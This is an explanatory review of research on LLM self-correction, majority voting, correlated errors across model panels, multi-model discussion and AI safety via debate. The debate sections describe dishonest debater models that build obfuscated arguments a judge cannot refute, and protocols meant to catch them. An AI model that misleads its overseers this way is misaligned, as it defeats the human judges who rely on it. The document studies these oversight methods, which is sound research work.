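A practical way for a model to check its work is to review it in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. The new session found 27% of the errors, compared with 28% for a single review in the original session. It raised fewer false alarms, but its overall advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. It clearly beat a second review in the original session, which found 23%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) recounts another of Song's experiments, in which a second round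 of review increased false alarms by 62%. The study was small, and Song excluded one set of results because the records couldn't be verified, so the evidence against repeated reviews is stronger than the evidence for new sessions.

### What newer tests found

CorrectBench, a benchmark by Tie and colleagues, compares 11 correction methods on everyday knowledge, mathematics and programming. Averaged over several models, chain-of-verification raised accuracy on primary-school mathematics from 86.5% to 92.2% and on harder mathematics from 75.1% to 79.3%. It lowered accuracy on one set of everyday-knowledge questions from 80.0% to 78.5%. Asking the models to reason step by step gave 92.0% accuracy on the primary-school problems, so the extra checking added almost nothing there.

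The largest improvement was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where chain-of-verification raised the score from 18.6% to 37.4%. GPQA offers four options per question, so random guessing should score about 25%. A starting score below that suggests that something other than a lack of scientific knowledge was holding the models back.

Chen and colleagues describe how a model can seem to correct a mistake when its first answer was only cut off. The scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text, so it marks a response wrong if the model runs out of space before stating its answer. A revision that states the answer then looks like a correction. If the revision runs out of space instead, it can seem to have spoiled a right answer. By changing the prompts, Chen and colleagues made reviews by the same models look harmful in one test and helpful in another. In five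 tests of two very large models, the apparent gain was as high as 27.5 percentage points, but none of it came from cases where the program could find both the original and the revised answer.

Review may also repair a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) compared three older models on 500 primary-school mathematics problems. DeepSeek answered 94% correctly and repaired 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 answered 66% correctly and repaired 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 29.1%. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that stronger models are left with deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic slips.

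The evidence for this explanation is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five, so its true repair rate could easily match the other models', and the models classified the errors themselves. But strong models are at a disadvantage under the formula even if this explanation is wrong. At their measured repair rates, GPT-3.5 would gain from a review that changed up to about 13% of its right answers to wrong ones, while DeepSeek would gain only if that share were below about 1%.

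Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, which tested five models. In one task, the model had to assign true or false to each variable in a logical expression to make the whole expression true. As with a sudoku, finding a solution is hard but checking one is easy. When the models reviewed their answers, they corrected about two-thirds of the errors and made almost no correct answers wrong. The table converts some of these results into the rates used in the formula.

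| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, open-answer reasoning | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 47.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
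| DeepSeek V3.1, expert-level exam | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |

On the expert-level exam, DeepSeek V3.1 changed most of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose because it had few right answers to begin with. This is weak evidence that it could recognise its mistakes. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare the reviews with using the same computation for fresh attempts, for instance by taking a majority vote. Some of the gains may therefore have come from trying again rather than from checking.

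### Models trained to check themselves

Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. These are called reasoning models. If stopping to say "wait" and going back often leads to the right answer, the model learns to do it more.

Teaching the same habit by imitation is harder. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes two failures that Kumar and colleagues identified in 2024. Models trained on examples of corrected errors either could fix another model's mistakes but not their own, or learned to write a good first answer and hardly revised it. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits this line of work with making self-correction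 usable. But reinforcement learning failed to produce self-correction in Korean in models that couldn't already reason well in the language.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot on Tsui's planted errors. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 91% of the time after an error in its own reply, compared with 57% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the long reasoning. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's rate to 90%. Tsui attributes much of the difference to training examples. Ordinary training conversations typically contain no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training one small model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

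Reasoning models don't seem to correct their final answers often. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of them wrote after first reaching a possible answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90% of these later passages confirmed the answer already given, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The extra reasoning used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

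Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on examples with different amounts of rechecking. Training on examples with six rounds instead of one raised accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. This fits with Tsui's results, because when a model corrects a mistake before it reaches a possible answer, the correction counts towards the accuracy of its first answer. Training on self-correction therefore seems to improve how models work through a problem more than how well they judge a finished answer.

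d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach in the middle of reasoning. These occurred in about 6% of over a million attempts by small models and usually went with lower accuracy. That may be partly because models change course more often on hard problems. Telling a model to reconsider when its token probabilities showed that it was uncertain worked better, and raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems by 8.4 points. Chen and colleagues, however, tried a published method of reviewing only low-confidence answers and couldn't reproduce its gain, so it is still unclear how widely this approach works.

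### Which of the older conclusions still hold?

The claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is now too broad. Stav and colleagues found improvements on all their sets of problems when they pooled the five models, and reasoning models recover from many planted errors. But Huang and colleagues' criticisms of earlier experiments still apply. A test of self-correction should start from a good first prompt and shouldn't use the correct answers to guide the review. Chen and colleagues' results show that the scoring program must also be able to read both answers.

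Models still have trouble judging answers that are hard to check. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to write test questions without copying existing ones. Reviewing their work improved their scores, but 85% of the reviews repeated the same type of failure. Reasoning models gained no more from reviewing their work than other models did.

Outside information still makes a review safer. When Tie and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise its answers with a method that looks up evidence, it corrected 47.1% of the wrong answers and changed 4.5% of the right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, revision improves overall accuracy only if the initial accuracy is below about 91%, compared with 84% for chain-of-verification. Another method, Reflexion, raised average accuracy on primary-school mathematics from 86.5% to 89.9% when the models could use outside tools, but accuracy fell to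 67.6% without them.

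## Does agreement among models show that an answer is right?

An answer that several models agree on is usually more likely to be right than one they disagree about. But in most tests the models don't make their mistakes independently, so a unanimous answer is wrong much more often than it would be if they did. Having the models discuss the question before they vote has raised accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others.

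### Asking one model many times

Self-consistency takes a vote among samples from a single model. The model reasons through the question several times, with some randomness in each run, and a program ignores the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones. If ten runs of a sum give 18 four times and six other numbers once each, the program returns 18, even though only 40% of the runs produced it.

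Self-consistency with 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on primary-school mathematics, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on questions about everyday knowledge. The baseline was one greedy answer, which used about a fortieth of the computation. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting solutions by the probability the model assigned them, but this made almost no difference because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

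As with MAKER's votes on each move, more samples can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) explains that the vote estimates which answer the model is most likely to give, and extra samples only make that estimate more precise. If a model gives the right answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over 40 samples will usually pick the wrong answer, and a vote over 4,000 almost certainly will.

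### The Condorcet jury theorem

Polling different models might avoid this problem, since one model's usual mistake may not be another's. The mathematical case for polling dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. In the theorem, voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each voter has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows.

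If three voters are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. That probability rises to about 0.90 with nine such voters and about 0.98 with 25.

Most real panels fall somewhere between full independence and always making the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

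effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The average of k independent votes has 1/k the variance of a single vote. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (k − 1)r, so k correlated votes have the same variance as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Nine voters with r = 0.391 are therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent voters. Adding voters with the same average correlation raises this number toward a limit of 1/r, or about 2.6.

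### Nine judges worth two votes

Those figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. To find out how well independent judges would have done, Kohli estimated how often each judge made each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated a panel whose judges voted independently at those rates. The simulated panel scored about 94%. Some items are harder for every judge, but differences in difficulty explained only 13.5% of the 22-point gap, even with ten levels of difficulty.

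All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it would have been if the judges had made their errors independently. The panel was wrong on one unanimous item in 11, while equally accurate independent judges would have been wrong on about one in 5,000.

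Kohli counted as correct the label that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On an ambiguous pair of sentences, the models may share a defensible reading that most annotators rejected, and so be marked wrong. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, which has fixed labels and asks judges to pick the better of two responses. There the panel was worth 1.99 votes, and its majority scored 92.7%, against 95.5% for the best judge.

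Simple remedies had little effect. Rewording the prompt left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points. An extra judge can make a panel less accurate by adding another vote for a mistake that other judges already make.

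### How common are shared mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. A model grading another model accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so the judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves.

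Models sometimes appear to share an error because the test is faulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, all 15 models failed five of the 305 multiple-choice questions. The hardest questions included some about a document that the models had not received and one with an answer option that contradicted itself.

At least one model was right on each of the other questions, yet a vote of all 15 was less accurate than the best single model. The benchmark's conclusion is that the models collectively know the answers but voting can't recover them. The first half is doubtful because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions, about the same share as in the benchmark.

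Tests without answer options are more informative about what a group of models knows. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model fails the same question, because a system that only chooses among the models' answers must fail it too. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, all the models tested failed the same 12.7% of them.

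Chen also proved that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models are each right half the time. In one case, all three fail on a quarter of the questions, and on each remaining quarter a different one fails alone. In the other case, all three succeed on a quarter of the questions, and on each remaining quarter a different pair fails. The correlation between any two models' errors is zero in both cases, but a majority vote scores 75% in the first and 25% in the second. The effective-votes formula can therefore show that a panel has little independence, but it can't predict the panel's accuracy.

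Choosing models that differ more from each other makes their majority answer somewhat more reliable. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models, including five versions of Qwen2.5-VL, answered questions about images. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model's correct answer lost the vote because related models shared an error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models picked for their diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the differences were small. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, they gave 9.0 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups.

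On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because they left more questions unanswered. This is better for a user who would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

### Can a system detect shared errors?

When two models agree, a system that looks for disagreement has nothing to flag. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest version of this problem, in which two models judge the same claims. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and r is the correlation between these errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is:

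false agreement = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and err independently, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept about 2.5%, so disagreement reveals only about half of the better model's mistakes.

The formula requires ground truth, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to identify some shared errors without it. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair "61 is smaller than 72" with "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both claims share an error.

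This method cannot detect what the researchers call a shared flip, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Each model is then consistent, and their verdicts look exactly like agreement on the truth. For example, if two models both accept the false claim in ten pairs out of 100, and both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the method detects six of the ten shared errors and misses four. Gorbett and colleagues showed that collecting more unlabelled verdicts can't reveal the other four without some assumption about which claims are true.

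In tests of 15 open models, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted on three of the datasets were false. The method could prove only 2% to 11% false. It works least well on models trained to judge opposite claims consistently, because almost all their remaining errors consist of accepting a false claim and rejecting its true opposite.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on the models' internal activations to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on data similar to its training data and between 0.64 and 0.66 on new datasets. Simpler classifiers, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, scored 0.90 on familiar data. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%,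 and with another type of classifier it didn't fall at all. A more accurate checker seems to help more in catching shared errors than one from a different developer.

### What happens when models discuss a question

In a multi-model discussion, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for two or more rounds before a final vote. Researchers often call this "multi-agent debate", though it has no judge. Unlike voting alone, discussion can in principle let a model that notices an error persuade the rest, and the group can even reach an answer that no model gave at first.

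*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, discussion does not change the models' expected chance of being right. In the paper's theory, each model holds points for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the model's points. After each round, the model adds one point to an answer for every model that gave that answer, including itself.

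Suppose that five copies of a model each start with seven points for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so each has a 70% chance of answering correctly. On average, 3.5 of their five first answers will be right. Each copy then reads all five and adds one point for each answer, which gives the right answer an average of 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 points out of 15, or 70% again. A particular discussion may raise or lower this chance, but its expected value stays at 70% in every round. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.

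The final vote can still become less accurate, because all five copies have read the same answers and now tend to shift in the same direction. If most of the first answers were wrong, every copy shifts towards the wrong answer. In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 83.7% of the time, compared with about 82.6% for a vote after one round of discussion.

The theorem requires each model's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the models it reads. Copies of one model that all read one another meet this condition. A weak model that reads only stronger ones doesn't, and its expected belief in the right answer rises. The theory also counts every answer equally, however good the reasoning behind it. This leaves out persuasion by argument, which is the main reason to hold a discussion, so the theory can't prove that discussion never helps.

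The experiments by Choi and colleagues are better evidence on that question. The average accuracy of the five participants stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. A single run of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged about 72% across seven sets of questions. A vote with no discussion scored 76.9%, while discussion scored 73.8% after two rounds, 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. But discussion beat the vote on some sets, including one on everyday knowledge, where it scored 85.7% after two rounds and the vote scored 83.0%.

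Choi and colleagues then had models keep their answers if they matched the previous round's majority. This raised the two-round score to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote. Letting models keep any correct answer raised the five-round score to 82.9%, but that rule requires knowing the correct answers. Huang and colleagues found the same flaw in early tests of self-correction.

### Ways to make discussion more accurate

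Discussion can improve the expected result if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10 and gave confident answers more weight. They proved that this raises expected belief in the right answer, provided that confident answers are right more often than unsure ones. In the example above, if each right answer added 1.2 points and each wrong one 0.8, one round would raise the expected figure from 70% to about 73%. Models are often overconfident, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train them to give better-calibrated scores and to use the scores they read.

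The second change was to sample ten answers and start from the five that differed most. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91%. The martingale still holds, because the models update their answers as before.

Choosing varied answers to start a discussion can also reduce the share that are right. If seven of the ten samples are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the five most varied answers include only two right ones. The proof that variety helps excludes such cases by assuming that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, discussion that started from varied answers scored below a plain vote for both models tested (74.3% against 76.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 68.7% against 71.1% for Llama 3.1 8B).

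With both changes, discussion beat the vote on every set of questions, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of this gain came from the training rather than the confidence scores. Llama models trained to choose the best answer without confidence scores got 89.1% on primary-school mathematics, compared with 89.0% with them.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to form a private critique of the discussion before they revise their answers. It proves that a model's expected belief in the right answer rises if the critique favours that answer more than the model's previous belief did. This proof and the one about confidence assume that the models already have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discussion can spread that ability through the group, but neither proof shows that discussion creates it.

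Another approach is to have models confer only when one is uncertain. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), one model leads and consults others, one at a time, only if its token probabilities indicate uncertainty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems, this method scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per problem, while a vote among seven samples scored 86.4% using 5,200. The difference in accuracy is only four problems, so the reduction in tokens is the clearer result. The method depends on the leader's token probabilities indicating when it might be wrong. In the same study, answers whose least certain token had a probability of at least 0.99 were still wrong 14.5% of the time, and the method will usually miss those errors because the leader doesn't consult other models when its probabilities are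 that high.

Without such changes, discussion has produced both gains and losses, as these results from the three studies show.

| Study | Model and task | Single run | Plain vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, everyday knowledge | 78.4% | 80.8% | 72.7% |
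| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, graduate-level science | 26.6% | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| Yoa and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, competition mathematics | 80.0% | 86.4% | 74.8% |
| Yoa and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, hardest competition mathematics | 79.8% | 84.7% | 86.4% |

Zhu and colleagues found that discussion tended to help more on harder sets of questions, where the first answers varied more. But for an individual question, how much the first answers varied hardly predicted whether discussion would help.

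Longer discussions don't seem to make models' answers more accurate. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested small groups of Llama 3 models on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose slightly with more models and fell slightly with more rounds of discussion before the vote. Having every model write an answer before reading the others improved performance by up to 3.3%, and restricting communication between models improved it by up to 7.4%.

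The models also agreed readily. Groups that had to reach a consensus did so in 1.4 rounds on average. When models could vote for as many answers as they liked, they approved so many that 59% of discussions ended without a decision. Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than the same agreement among models that answered separately.

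## Does having models argue help a judge find the truth?

Debate between models has made some judges more accurate, mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked or were better at spotting errors. In other experiments, it made no difference or lowered the judge's accuracy.

### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

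In one example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, instead of listing every argument for each place. If both are arguing as well as possible, that one line is evidence about all the others. Similarly, a beginner who can't judge a move in the board game Go can watch two strong players finish the game and then count the score.

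A short debate can cover a very large calculation. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below 2^40, which is about a trillion, and how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks out a wrong one. The first debater then splits that half. After 40 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

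Real debaters don't play perfectly, so the proposal depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a claim that Irving and colleagues say needs testing. They tried debate on images of handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the program chose the honest debater's digit on 88.9% of images. This fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. The debaters also couldn't fake pixels in the way that they could make false statements in a written debate.

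### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions with counterintuitive answers. They reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, take a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range in which its smaller factor must lie into ten parts, and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false, but nobody knows a practical way to find out which. The honest debater has to challenge one, with a one-in-ten chance of choosing correctly. The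 dishonest debater then divides that part into ten smaller parts, and they repeat the process. After six rounds, the chance that they are still discussing a false statement is one in a million, so the judge will almost always check a true statement and side with the dishonest debater.

Barnes and Christiano thought an honest debater could probably win this debate by explaining that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. In the physics debates, however, the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. Both could contain dozens of statements, many of which could undermine the conclusion on their own if wrong.

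Barnes and Christiano also described a general way to build such arguments. The debater picks a related statement that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for that statement, then repeats this with others. If the answer is wrong, ten such statements will include about five false ones, which the debater can use to support the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

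### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the second debater an easier job than finding the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. That part becomes the next claim, and they continue until they reach a claim a person can judge.

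In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities differ from its previous estimate in the direction the prover named, and loses points if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the new probabilities. More points are at stake in each successive round, so an honest prover can recover from earlier losses.

In the factoring example, one of the ten statements is false, but neither the estimator nor the prover can identify which. The estimator therefore gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true statement, for which 90% is ten percentage points too low. When the prover splits that statement into ten, the estimator gives each part 99%, which is probably only one point too low. By the sixth round, the likely error is a ten-thousandth of a point. A prover that always chooses "too low" will nearly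 always win a tiny amount, but once in a million debates it will lose almost everything at stake in the last round, so on average it gains nothing by obfuscating.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the estimator can find suitable probabilities without using much more computation than the prover, as long as each claim has only a few parts. For an honest prover to win, its argument must also be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion:

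chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × the largest chance that any one part is wrong

ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most 8%, even if their errors tend to occur together. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, so a 2% chance of error in each step can give up to a 20% chance that the conclusion changes. The protocol saves work over checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts.

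Many good arguments don't meet this condition. If the prover can't find a stable argument for a true conclusion, the protocol rejects the conclusion, because it can't distinguish a good but unstable argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that enough independent evidence for a conclusion makes a stable argument possible, but they leave open how often such evidence exists. In the discussion of their post, Barnes said the protocol did not solve the original physics examples and excluded arguments in which every step must hold. The researchers have since corrected an error in their main theorem by changing the definition of stability, but the protocol still helps little with long chains of necessary steps.

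The prover must also know the right answer to every part, and the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows, or the prover could hide a flaw that only it can detect. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), even a debate that reaches the right verdict through accurate statements may mislead the judge about other things, because the debaters choose what else to reveal. Little evidence exists yet on how the protocol works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used it to train small models, but the models hardly learned, and the experiment didn't include obfuscated arguments.

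### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Early experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debates of one or two turns, tested in 2022, didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). That paper tested longer debates in which the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't read. Judges did better than with consultancy, the usual baseline, in which a single debater argues for one answer unopposed. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found similar gains with language models as debaters. But when Kenton and colleagues tested tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the judge could see everything, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. So some of the gains with hidden texts probably came from showing the judge the right passage rather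 than helping the judge weigh arguments.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case, in which the judge can see both the problem and the proposed answer. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

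They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even if most answers are right. The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy, and how often the judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
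|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had written. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough to make debate help.

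Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged, so a single independent critique would have done nearly as well with less computation. Debate's extra computation doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because replacing the critic with a second consultant on the programming problems didn't produce the same improvement. Elasky and colleagues didn't run this comparison on the puzzles.

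Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In every pairing, both conditions were met or neither was, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. But both are easy to measure on questions with known answers before anyone relies on a debate.

### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could correct people's existing beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose a statement from a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

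The analysis covered 507 human decisions across five versions of the experiment. Among people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a change that would be unlikely if debate had no effect (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that debate is better than consultancy. Judging from the percentages, only about 92 people took part in the debate version and 80 in the consultancy version. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and the two groups finished only nine points apart. No outside experts checked the statements.

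In another version, participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. This score is close to the 57.6% for the original question, so Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the groups were so small that the true difference between the two scores could be more than ten points in either direction.

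Combining several people's decisions improved accuracy more than having them talk. When the researchers took votes within groups after the debate and gave more weight to confident people, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. In a separate version, people discussed the question after reading the debate, and their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

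Results for model judges were mixed. When the judges weren't told to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told the judges to start with true or false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's.

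### Letting the debaters change their minds

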